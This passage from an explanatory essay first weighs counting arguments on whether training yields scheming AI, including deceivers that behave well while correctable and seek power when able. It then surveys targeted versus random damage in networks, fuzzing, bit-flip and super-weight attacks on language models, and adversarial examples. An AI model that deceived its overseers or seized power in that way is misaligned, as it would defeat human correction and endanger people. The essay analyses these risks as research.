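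Other defenders say that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues for counting the algorithms or parameter settings that produce a behaviour (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Many more settings usually produce a simple function than a complicated one, because a simple function leaves more parameters free to vary. Among programs 100 bits long, for example, a rule that needs 10 bits leaves 90 free, so it appears in 2^90 programs. A rule that needs 60 bits appears in 2^40, about a quadrillion times fewer. Counting this way implies that networks will learn simple patterns and apply them to new cases, so the overfitting example doesn't refute it.

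Steven Byrnes, in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's post, uses the same idea to argue that there is danger. A list of possible goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" has many more entries than one that holds only "helpfulness". Equivalently, a program that fixes the words "the goal is" and leaves the rest to chance is shorter than one that also spells out "helpfulness". He concedes that deception takes extra computation, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the story it tells, and that we learn very little from counting if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

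The revised argument is coherent, but it depends on the empirical premise that more parameter settings of a real network lead to scheming than to honesty, which nobody has measured. When people counted functions instead, it was at least clear why there should be more schemers. The length of a goal's description in English also doesn't show how many bits the goal takes up in a network that has learned from human writing. Helpfulness may take few bits to specify in a network that already has a detailed concept of it.

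There is also evidence that small changes in training can rule out an overwhelming number of wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The AI learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Putting the coin in a random place in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. Countless peculiar rules that weren't about coins would also have matched those games, but the AI didn't learn any of them. The example is a limited guide to scheming, because a simple game-playing program can't work out that its makers are testing it.

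A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* proposed a more careful count. Of all the possible parameter settings of an enormous network, a few would produce a superintelligence, and only a vanishingly small share of those superintelligences would be friendly. The post's author replied with an analogy to DNA. Of all the sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet it is not hard to set up a selection process that makes legs common. Nobody knows how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably produces AI that doesn't kill people, and he doesn't conclude that it is easy.

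Selection can test directly for working legs and for learning that generalises, because an animal that can't move starves and a network that has merely memorised its examples fails on new ones. Friendliness is harder to test. Training can test whether an AI behaves well while people can still correct it, but it can't easily test what the AI would do with a real chance of taking control, which is where an honest system and a schemer would differ. The success of deep learning is therefore good evidence that training finds competent systems, but weaker evidence about how they would use power they have never had.

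### What remains of the argument

Several parts of the argument hold up. A powerful agent with badly wrong goals could be extremely dangerous even if almost all random actions are harmless. Having more options is useful for a wide range of goals, and near-absolute power would tempt most agents that could get it easily. But the argument fails when it infers the probability that an AI will have a harmful goal from the number of possible harmful goals. That probability depends on how training selects goals, which can't be determined by counting them.

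That leaves the probability unknown, and it need not be small. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Cappelen and colleagues suggest estimating the danger in separate steps: how likely an AI is to seek power and survival, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely catastrophe is if both happen. They need instrumental convergence to lower the probability of successful alignment by only a few percentage points. This is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's, that catastrophe is the default outcome, and the objections of Gallow and Thorstad do little to undermine it.

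A catastrophe of this kind would be targeted harm, so sampling an AI's ordinary behaviour would give little evidence about the danger. A system could behave harmlessly in a billion ordinary runs and still have a goal that leads it to search for a rare harmful plan.

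## Random failure and targeted attack in networks

Nobody knows how to draw an AI's goals at random, but a random choice of nodes in a network is easy to define. A network is a set of nodes joined by links, such as computers joined by cables or power stations joined by transmission lines. A researcher can remove nodes at random to imitate accidental failures, or remove the nodes with the most links first to imitate an attack. The network is the same in both cases, so any difference in damage comes from how the researcher chose the nodes.

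A node's degree is its number of links. The largest connected cluster is the biggest group of nodes in which a path of links joins every pair. Most of this research counts a network as destroyed when its largest connected cluster no longer holds a substantial share of the nodes. This threshold marks breakdown, which is far short of catastrophe.

### The experiments of 2000

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, simulated both kinds of removal on two artificial networks. Each had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so the mean degree was 4. One was a random network, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, so most nodes had a degree close to the average.

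The second network was scale-free, which means that the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^−α for some fixed exponent α. In this model α is 3, so nodes with 40 links are about one-eighth as common as nodes with 20. Nodes with very many links, called hubs, are few but far more common than in a random network. The researchers grew the network one node at a time and made each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links.

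They first measured each network's diameter, which they defined as the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. Removing up to 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random left the diameter unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the random network, which has no real hubs, removing the most-linked nodes first had about the same effect on the diameter as removing nodes at random.

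The largest cluster in the scale-free network also held up better under random removal than under attack. Random removal shrank it slowly, as single nodes dropped off its edge. Attack broke it into small pieces once about 18% of the nodes had gone, whereas removing the same share at random left a large cluster.

Albert and colleagues then tested maps of two real networks. Each of the 6,209 nodes in their Internet map was a separately run network, such as that of an internet provider. Removing 2.5% of these nodes at random had no effect on the diameter. That share is about eight times the 0.33% failure rate they cite for Internet routers, the machines that pass messages on. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the diameter, and the map broke into disconnected pieces when about 3% were removed. A sample of the World Wide Web with 325,729 pages broke up in the same way when the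 best-connected 6.7% of pages were removed.

### Where the thresholds come from

*Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2000) bases its analysis of random removal on the condition for a large cluster to hold together. Someone who arrives at a node along one link must find, on average, at least one other link to leave by.

A traveller who follows links reaches well-connected nodes more often, in proportion to their degree. The average degree of a node reached in this way is therefore higher than the plain average. It equals the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree, a ratio called κ (kappa). One of these κ links is the one the traveller came in by, which leaves κ − 1 to go on with. If a fraction f of the nodes fails at random, each onward link still leads somewhere with probability 1 − f. The large cluster disappears when (1 − f)(κ − 1) falls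 to 1, so the threshold is

f_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

In a large random network with a mean degree of 4, the mean squared degree is 4² + 4 = 20, so κ = 5 and f_c = 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Albert and Barabási's review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* explains that for any random network the formula reduces to one minus the reciprocal of the mean degree. A random network with more links per node can therefore survive more failures.

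In a scale-free network with an exponent between 2 and 3, the mean degree approaches a fixed value as the network grows, but the mean squared degree keeps increasing. This is because squaring gives heavy weight to the largest hubs, and larger networks have larger hubs. With an exponent of 2.5, roughly the figure for the Internet, the biggest hub in a network of N nodes has about N^(2/3) links, and κ grows like N^(1/3). For a million nodes, κ is about 100 and the threshold f_c is about 99%. As N increases, f_c approaches 1, because random removal almost always leaves enough hubs to keep the remaining network connected.

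An attack removes those hubs. In *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), Cohen, Erez and colleagues model two effects of this. The network loses its highest-degree nodes, which lowers κ, and the remaining nodes lose their links to them. With an exponent of 2.5, the best-connected fraction f of nodes holds about f^(1/3) of all link ends, so the top 1% holds about 22% and the top 3% about 31%. The attack threshold is a few per cent of the nodes for every exponent they consider.

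The same condition works for the artificial networks of 2000 if we count onward links only at the nodes that remain after the attack. It predicts that the scale-free network breaks up when about 17% of its nodes are removed, close to the simulated 18%. For the random network it predicts about 36%, compared with 75% when nodes are removed at random. Targeted removal therefore roughly halves the threshold, even in a network without real hubs.

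Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009), in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, rechecked the proofs and ran many more experiments. They conclude that the basic results are true and important but "much less striking than generally thought", and that simple facts explain the differences. The figures above support these conclusions. The most connected 18% of nodes in the scale-free network include every node with six or more links, which is far more than a handful of hubs. Removing them destroys roughly 70% of the links, while removing 18% of the nodes at random destroys about a third. The random network also tolerates random failure well. After it loses 18% of its nodes this way, about 96% of the survivors are still connected to each other.

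A high threshold can also overstate a network's resilience to random failure. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues (2005) simulated networks of a million nodes with an exponent of 2.5, in which many nodes had only one link. The largest cluster held 60% of the nodes at the start. Once half the nodes had failed, it held only about 25% of the surviving nodes, and it vanished at a failure rate of about 90% rather than 99%. Users would have given up on such a network long before it reached its threshold. But real failure rates are nowhere near 50%, so this correction does little to weaken the contrast between random failure and targeted attack.

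### How rarely chance picks the right nodes

To break up the Internet map of 2000, an attacker had to remove the best-connected 3% of nodes, or about 186. A random draw of 186 nodes would include five or six of these on average. The chance that it would include all ten of the best-connected nodes is about 0.03^10, or less than one in a thousand trillion.

*Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods researchers have since developed for finding the most damaging set of nodes. In one example, a corruption network of 309 nodes, the best method needed only about 20 removals. There are about 10^31 possible sets of 20 nodes in that network. Even if a trillion of those sets did as much damage, a random choice would have a probability of only about 10^-19 of hitting one.

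Finding the best set of nodes to remove is hard for an attacker too. A network of only 50 nodes has 2^50 possible sets, about 10^15, and nobody knows a method that finds the best one quickly in every network. But attackers don't need the best set. A computer can sort 10,000 nodes by degree in a fraction of a second, and removing the highest-degree nodes first is enough to break a scale-free network. A node's degree guides the attacker in the same way that the clicking dial guides someone trying to open the combination lock.

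An attacker needs accurate knowledge of a network to target it well. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* describes an Internet model of 6,470 nodes in which the biggest hub has 1,458 links. An attack is far less effective if the attacker doesn't know about this one hub and so misses it. Keeping a network's structure secret can therefore bring the effect of an attack somewhat closer to that of random failure.

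The share of possible removals that would destroy a network depends on the measure, as it did for the traffic lights. If every possible set of nodes has equal weight, each node has a 50% chance of being removed, so in a large network nearly every set contains close to half of the nodes. A random network with a mean degree of 2.1 has a threshold of 52%, so almost none of these sets would destroy it. Reducing the mean degree only slightly, to 1.9, lowers the threshold to 47%, and almost all of them would. If nodes fail independently at a realistic rate, such as 0.33%, the harmful share is negligible in both networks.

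Biologists have calculated a harmful fraction of this kind for living cells. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* covers 489 models of the chemical reactions in bacteria and fungi. It defines a cell's probability of failure as the weighted share of all combinations of disabling mutations that stop the network from working. Calculating it exactly would require a list of every minimal cut set, a set of reactions whose loss is fatal only if all of them are lost. In practice, the smallest cut sets are enough for a good estimate.

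If, for illustration, each reaction fails independently with probability 1/1,000, a single essential reaction contributes 10^-3 to the probability of system failure, and a pair whose joint loss is fatal contributes 10^-6. A thousand such pairs therefore add about as much risk as one essential reaction. The chance of accidental failure depends mostly on the smallest number of reactions that must fail together to be fatal. Whether that number is one or three matters much less to an attacker who can disable any reaction at will.

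### Designs that fit the expected faults

Hubs are only one source of this kind of weakness. *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by Carlson and Doyle, describes another, which arises when design or evolution tunes a system to perform well in the face of particular hazards. A system in this state, which they call highly optimised tolerance, withstands those hazards but is unusually sensitive to others, including small flaws in its design.

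Their model is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which is empty or has a tree. A spark lands on one square. If that square has a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of squares that still have trees afterwards. If trees are placed at random, the yield rises with their density only up to a critical point. Beyond that point, a single cluster of connected trees runs through the whole forest, and one spark can burn most of it.

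Carlson and Doyle then planted the trees one at a time, always on the square that would most improve the expected yield, given where sparks were likely to land. The yield rose above 90%. The forest had neat firebreaks, with small patches of trees where sparks were common and large patches where they were rare. Almost no forests of the same density are this safe. When a dense forest is planted at random, a spark normally causes disaster, so somebody has to select a safe layout deliberately.

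The firebreaks protect the forest only as long as the sparks land where the planter expected. If sparks fall evenly on a forest designed for concentrated sparks, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire spread to the next patch, whereas one more tree in a randomly planted forest makes hardly any difference.

A simpler invented forest shows the size of the trade-off. It has 500 trees in its western half and 500 in its eastern half, and the owner can afford enough firebreaks to divide it into 51 plots. Ninety-nine per cent of the sparks land in the west. To minimise the expected loss, the owner makes about 46 plots of 11 trees each in the west and 5 plots of 100 trees each in the east.

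| Where the spark lands | Trees lost, tuned plots | Trees lost, even plots |
|---|---|---|
| 99% in the west, as expected | 12 | 20 |
| Equally often in each half | 55 | 20 |
| Where an arsonist can burn most | 100 | 20 |

The tuned design saves eight trees per fire in normal years. But it loses nearly three times as many trees as even spacing does when the weather changes, and five times as many to an arsonist. Accidents and attacks both do their damage in the same neglected half, so a record of small fires under the old conditions is weak evidence about either. Bishop's program, which has a barely tested branch, is similar.

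Carlson and Doyle stress that their model forest doesn't realistically represent any particular system. They see the same pattern in the crash of the Ariane 5 rocket, which they blame on software, and in power grids, where protective equipment copes with most disturbances but an apparently harmless event sometimes sets off a very large failure. These examples illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is. At least one study has tested it more directly. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (*A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, 2008) analysed three computer models of how cells divide and found that the fragile mechanisms include targets of drugs in clinical cancer trials.

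Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that advanced systems are complex mainly because complexity makes them robust, but that it also creates new weaknesses. If they are right, engineers can't remove every weakness by adding protection, but they can accept a somewhat lower yield in return for safety over a wider range of hazards, as the owner of the evenly spaced forest does.

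### Networks that depend on each other

Hubs protect a single network against random failure, but this protection can fail when two networks depend on each other. A power station may need a computer network to control it, and the computers need electricity. In a 2010 model by Buldyrev and co-authors, every node has a partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and the node itself belongs to the largest cluster of its own network.

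If some power stations fail at random, the computers that depend on them stop. This splits the computer network into pieces, and the smaller pieces stop as well. Power stations that relied on those computers then fail, which cuts off more stations and computers. The failures spread back and forth between the two networks until they stop or nothing is left working.

For two random networks with a mean degree of 4, the share S of nodes that still work at the end satisfies

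S = (1 − f)(1 − e^(−4S))²,

where f is the fraction that failed at the start. The bracket is squared because a node needs a connection to the working cluster in both networks. For a single network the equation is the same without the square, and S shrinks smoothly to zero as f approaches 75%. With the square, the threshold is only about 39%, and the collapse is sudden. Just below the threshold about 31% of the nodes still work, and just above it none do. An operator who watched the working share decline would get little warning.

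*The Failure Tolerance of Mechatronic Software Systems to Random and Targeted Attacks* (Kasthurirathna, Dong and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research which found that an uneven spread of links makes interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failure, although it makes a single network less vulnerable. A hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one link, and if that node fails, so does the hub. Adding links between networks can also do harm, even if each network would benefit from more links within it.

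In one set of simulations of machines run by software, the most damaging attack targeted the nodes with the highest betweenness rather than those with the most links. Betweenness measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a node. A node with only two links can have a high betweenness if it is the only bridge between two large groups. For an attacker who can calculate it, betweenness is therefore a better guide to which nodes to attack than the number of links.

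Random failure of 39% of all nodes is still an extreme event, so the model doesn't show that ordinary accidents will bring down linked infrastructure. Real dependence is also often partial or one-way. *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how trains stopped and airlines cancelled flights when Italy lost power in 2003. Trains don't supply power stations with electricity in return. But the model shows that assessing each network separately can greatly overstate how well the two withstand failure together.

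### How far the result reaches

Doyle and co-authors objected in 2005 that the physical Internet doesn't have the structure that the scale-free model assumes. A router can handle only a limited amount of traffic, so engineers have to choose between giving it many slow links and giving it a few fast ones. The routers with the most links therefore tend to be at the edge, where they collect the traffic of many homes and offices. The core consists of fast routers with fairly few links, and traffic can be routed around any one of them. Destroying a hub at the edge cuts off hardly anyone except its own customers. Two networks with the same list of degrees can therefore respond to an attack in very different ways, depending on where the hubs are.

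This is a strong objection to the popular idea that the Internet would break apart if it lost a few central machines. It applies less directly to the map that Albert and colleagues used, which showed links between whole providers, not between routers. But removing a node from that map means shutting down an entire provider, and the attack that broke the map apart would require shutting down nearly 200 of the best-connected ones. The calculation does not account for how hard each removal is. Artime and colleagues note that newer methods can treat some nodes as harder to remove than others, which can change the best targets.

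The models also leave out time. Link and colleagues point out that people repair the Internet as it breaks, so random faults spread over a year don't add up as they do in a simulation that never replaces a node. Repair probably helps more against scattered accidents than against an attack that disables many hubs in the same hour. But accidents can also disable many hubs at once. If ten hubs are each down 0.33% of the time, independently, the probability that all ten are down together is about 10^-25, whereas one faulty update to software they share could take them all down.

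Connectivity only roughly measures what people want from a network. Artime and colleagues find no agreement in the field on when a network counts as destroyed. Researchers have stopped their attacks when the largest cluster was down to 1%, 10%, 18% or even 80% of its original size. An attack that looks efficient by one standard may look poor by another, and in a comparison across many real networks no method of attack was always the best. The review also describes evidence from social, biological and transport networks that information flow can break down before the network falls into pieces. Cohen and colleagues had found a related effect in theory, with paths becoming very long shortly before the break-up. The thresholds for break-up therefore overestimate how much damage a network can take and still work well.

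Some studies measure the service a network provides. *Perspectives on Robustness and Resilience of Complex Networks* summarises an article that examines how much power a grid of wind plants loses under uncertain winds and under attacks on the communication between plants. Lost power is a closer measure of harm than lost links, because people need the electricity.

Breaking up a network can prevent harm. Vaccinating the people with the most contacts is mathematically an attack on hubs, and it breaks up the network through which a disease spreads. Albert and colleagues mention drugs that kill bacteria as another useful attack. But some of the worst things that can happen on a network require it to stay in one piece. A person who wants to spread malicious software to a million computers, for example, needs the hubs to keep working. Doyle and co-authors saw the Internet's more serious weakness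 in components that keep running but misbehave, such as hijacked ones, rather than in components that stop.

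## Random and chosen damage in software and neural networks

Software is easier to experiment on than a power grid, because a computer can run the same program millions of times and a failure doesn't cause a blackout. Researchers have disturbed programs for more than 35 years, first with random inputs and later with inputs chosen by a search. Most of these experiments count a failure when a program crashes (stops abnormally) or hangs (stops responding), so they measure breakdown, as most research on networks does.

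### Random characters

In the late 1980s, a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line when rain caused stray characters to appear among his commands. He was surprised that they crashed programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) investigated this in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a program, fuzz, that produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities, the standard programs supplied with the Unix operating system. Each utility received a dozen kinds of random input, most of them between 1,000 and 100,000 characters long. On the six versions of Unix they tested most fully, between 24% and 33% of the utilities crashed or hung. The failures included vi and emacs, the most popular text editors. A version that IBM had tested before release did about as badly as the others.

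These figures are the share of programs that failed, not the share of inputs that made them fail. But if a crash counts as harm, a program that fails at least once in a dozen tries probably has a harmful fraction of at least a few per cent under random characters. People who used the same programs every day presumably met the faults much less often, since they don't normally type thousands of random characters.

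One fault shows how a chance discovery can help a deliberate search. The random tests produced a short string, !o%8f, that crashed one version of csh, a program that runs typed commands. The researchers worked out that csh was treating part of the string as an instruction to print a number eight characters wide. They then wrote a second string by hand, which specified a number 888,888,888 characters wide, and it hung most versions of csh.

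Programmers now call this kind of testing fuzzing. When the group repeated the study five years later, in *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), a "distressingly large number" of utilities still crashed. In 2000 they sent random but valid mouse clicks and keystrokes to Windows programs, and at least 45% crashed or hung, according to a later study of Apple computers by Miller, Cooksey and colleagues.

### Tests that use feedback

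Random input rarely gets past a program's first checks, so it mostly finds faults in the code that runs before them. Suppose a program opens a file and continues only if the first four bytes match a particular code. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random file passes the check about once in 4.3 billion tries, and random testing will almost never reach a fault in the code that follows. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) makes the same point about any condition that few inputs satisfy. If the tester could see when each byte was right, 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries would always be enough.

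Coverage-guided fuzzing supplies feedback of this kind. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes how the most influential tool, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), works. AFL first adds markers that record which branches, or alternative paths, the program takes. It then runs the program on an input. If the run takes a branch that no earlier run took, AFL keeps the input and makes small random changes to it, such as flipping bits, deleting blocks or splicing in part of another input. Because each kept input becomes a starting point for further changes, AFL can reach a fault in several steps rather than with a single change.

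AFL cannot detect partial progress if the program compares all four bytes in one step, because a file with three correct bytes takes the same branch as a file with none. AFL also tends to concentrate on paths that are easy to reach, and a successor called FairFuzz corrects for this by favouring rare branches. Other tools analyse the program's code and calculate which input would satisfy a condition.

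*FuzzBox* (2025) directly compares searches for software faults with and without feedback about which branches each input reached. The researchers planted an "easy" and a "hard" fault in each of three small programs, then ran both searches with the same starting inputs and the same method of making random changes.

| Program and planted fault | Inputs tried with feedback | Inputs tried without feedback |
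|---|---|---|
| Data reader, "easy" | 95,481 | 397,629 |
| Data reader, "hard" | 53,100 | 71,173 |
| Email address reader, "easy" | 2,817 | over 200,000, not found |
| Email address reader, "hard" | 16,960 | 54,963 |
| Calculator, "easy" | 5,028 | 339 |
| Calculator, "hard" | 209,312 | over 300,000, not found |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact ratios are partly due to chance. Feedback helped in five of the six cases, though often by a factor of four or less. In the sixth, simple changes were enough to trigger the fault, and the search with feedback needed 15 times as many inputs as the search without it.

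The researchers also looked for three known security holes in the software of two internet routers and a camera. The search with feedback needed 25, 114 and 13 inputs to find them, and the search without feedback needed 39, 145 and 13. The difference was small because the researchers had already narrowed the search by starting from a valid request to the vulnerable function and changing only the relevant part of it.

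Since 2016 Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that applies guided fuzzing to open-source software. In May 2017 Google reported that the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. A hundred days at that rate would come to 10^15 inputs, or about a trillion for every distinct bug.

Even so, many faults survive. Projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz for years can still contain serious vulnerabilities, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. One reason is that the service only tests code for which somebody has written a fuzz target, a small program that passes inputs to one part of the software. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, report that Google began using AI to write these targets in 2023, which widened the tests' coverage. The new targets exposed 26 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity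 Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. One had been present for two decades in OpenSSL, a library that most secure websites rely on.

OpenSSL's maintainers announced twelve more vulnerabilities in January 2026. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company AISLE as saying that its AI system found all of them within a few months. OSS-Fuzz was already testing OpenSSL, so software can run harmlessly a vast number of times and still contain a dozen undiscovered vulnerabilities, which a different kind of search may find quickly.

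### From a crash to a security hole

A crash stops a program, whereas an attacker who exploits a security hole can make the program, for example, reveal a password or run the attacker's instructions. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Does Programming Language Matter?*, write that OSS-Fuzz has helped to fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, so between a fifth and about a quarter of the faults it finds are potential security holes. They also cite an earlier analysis of 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs, 52% of which mainly made software unavailable, for instance by crashing it or using up its memory.

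A single software fault can let random input crash a program and let an attacker take it over. The Unix utility tsort sets aside space for words of about 50 characters. If a word is longer, tsort writes the rest of it over neighbouring memory. In programs with this fault, that memory may hold the address of the instruction the computer should carry out next. Random characters turn the address into nonsense, and the program crashes. An attacker can instead choose characters that form the address of instructions they want to run. If addresses are 32 bits long and only one address works for the attacker, random characters produce it about once in 4.3 billion overflows. Counting only takeovers, the harmful fraction is therefore close to zero for random input and close to one for an attacker who understands the fault.

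Such attacks were already happening when Miller and his co-authors ran their tests. The Internet worm, a program that had recently spread itself across the early Internet, got into computers partly through a Unix routine called gets, which reads text without limiting its length. In the tests, random characters crashed the utilities ftp and telnet through the same routine. The tests had found places where a similar attack might work, although no random input had come close to carrying one out.

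The share of faults that attackers can use also depends on a program's design. The programming language Rust checks how a program uses memory before it runs, which prevents most overflows of this kind. Shirai and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz detects in Rust projects are vulnerabilities, although those vulnerabilities tend to be more critical. Fuzzing mostly detects faults that make a program crash or misuse memory, so these percentages don't cover every vulnerability. For example, fuzzing would normally miss a fault that shows one customer another customer's records.

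### Flipped bits in neural networks

Researchers can disturb a neural network's weights, also called its parameters. A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and a hardware fault or an attacker with access to the memory can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0.

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) compared random and chosen bit flips in ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They stored its weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which took 93 million bits. Flipping 13 chosen bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. The search chose one bit at a time and used the measured damage from each flip to guide the next choice. Larger networks were no safer, and ResNet-50, with 204 million bits, needed only 11 flips.

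The experiment shows that ruinous sets of bits are uncommon, but it doesn't establish how uncommon. There are about 10^94 ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, and a limited number of random trials can't distinguish whether one in a million of those sets is ruinous or only a fraction of 10^-50.

Later work found that an attacker may be able to choose which weights to change without running the network or seeing any data. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped only sign bits, which reverses a weight's sign but keeps its size. One version of their method needs only a simple rule based on general knowledge of how networks work, much as a count of each node's connections is enough to find the hubs of a communication network. In 48 image classifiers, flipping as many as 100,000 random sign bits often did little damage, while flipping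 ten chosen ones cut accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of the classifiers.

Galil and colleagues then tested three language models on 50 mathematics problems. The first row below gives Rakin and colleagues' result for comparison, and the remaining rows show the results of these tests.

| Model | Accuracy before | After chosen flips | After random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 70% | 0.1% (13 flips) | 69% (100 flips) |
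| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 0% (2 flips) | 70% (27 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 4% (28 flips) | 80% (100 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 0% (17 flips) | 92% (100 flips) |

Each of the 50 problems is worth two percentage points, so the smallest losses may be noise, though the large gaps can't be. The simple rule doesn't always work. In Qwen3-4B, 30 flips chosen by one version of it removed only 2.3% of the model's accuracy, and the researchers had to use a refined version or search more of the network.

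Random flips did more damage to the language models than to most of the image classifiers. Galil and colleagues suggest this is because a language model writes one piece of text at a time, building on what it has already written, so small errors can accumulate.

The results depend heavily on which bits can flip. Many networks store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale) and 23 for the remaining digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a typical weight multiplies it by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. Flipping this bit in a randomly chosen weight is therefore nearly as destructive as a targeted attack. Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip was enough to ruin ResNet-18, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B one reduced accuracy to 6%.

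In the version with 32-bit weights, one bit in 32 is the highest exponent bit of a weight. If flipping any of these bits ruins the network, ten random flips in its memory have a 27% chance of ruining it, and a hundred have a 96% chance. A hundred random flips barely affected the version with 8-bit weights, because no flip in that format can make a weight enormous. The two versions give nearly the same answers when undamaged, but the fractions of random flips that harm them differ greatly.

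Accidental bit flips are also easier to prevent than deliberate ones. Error-correcting memory repairs isolated flips, but Rakin and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past it. Rakin and colleagues also tried training the network to tolerate flips, but this didn't help because other vulnerable bits always remained. Galil and colleagues had more success protecting the small share of sign bits that matter most.

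### Single weights and small groups

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single weight to zero can reduce some language models' accuracy to the level of guessing and raise their perplexity a thousandfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A value of 10 means its predictions are as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words.

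*The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of research it took part in, describes Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. Removing its one "super weight" leaves the model unable to write anything meaningful, whereas removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger, makes it only slightly worse. The super weight produces a very large signal that passes through all later layers and makes common words such as "the" less likely. Without it, the model produces those words in place of ones that carry meaning. If a fault removed one weight at random, the chance of it being the super weight would be about one in seven billion.

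Some models have no such weak point, or none that is easy to find. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models for which Yu and colleagues had published the locations of the super weights. In five other models they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. The experiment doesn't show whether those models are sturdier or whether their critical weights are not the largest ones.

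The measured damage also depends on the test. In OLMo-7B, one of the five confirmed cases, perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,000. But the model still answered 60.5% of a set of four-choice questions correctly, compared with 73.3% before the damage and 25% for guessing.

Other studies have found similar weak points in larger parts of models. Qin and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, destroyed a model's command of language by switching off between three and ten neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B divides part of its work among 6,144 sub-networks called experts, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of them makes it repeat itself uninformatively. A random choice of three experts would pick exactly those about once in 39 billion tries. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the strongest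 internal channel had the same effect on LLaDA-8B but only slightly reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B. Extreme dependence on a few parts is therefore common in language models but not universal.

### What a ruined model does

A model damaged in these ways is usually useless rather than dangerous. After two chosen flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered mathematics problems by repeatedly promising to help solve them. After four flips chosen by another method, it kept repeating that it was a student. Nobody could use such a model to plan a crime, and its users would notice the fault at once.

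Damage is more worrying when the output still looks normal. Galil and colleagues also flipped single bits in two systems that find objects in photographs. One still traced the outline of a dog accurately but gave it the wrong label. The other missed the dog and reported a bird on its tail. Such errors would be a nuisance in a photo album, but a car that relied on such a system could hit someone. As with the burnt-out transmission line, most of the conditions for harm lie outside the damaged part.

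These searches were only for damage that reduces accuracy. Damage that left a model fluent but made it act against its users' interests would be different and probably much rarer among possible changes, and the results above don't show how hard it would be to find.

### Why errors lie close to almost every noisy image

An attacker can also leave a network intact and change its input. Tiny changes to a photograph, often too small for people to notice, can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use geometry to explain why a misclassified image can be so close to the original even when random noise rarely causes an error.

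A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Gaussian noise of scale σ adds an independent random amount to each number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This moves the image a distance close to σ × √150,528, or about 388σ.

The error set is the set of all images that the classifier gets wrong, and μ is the probability that a noisy copy of the original image falls in it. Suppose first that the error set is everything on the far side of a flat boundary, at distance d from the original. Only movement straight towards the boundary matters, and the noise in that one direction is a single draw from the bell curve. The probability of an error is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Solving for the distance gives

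d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

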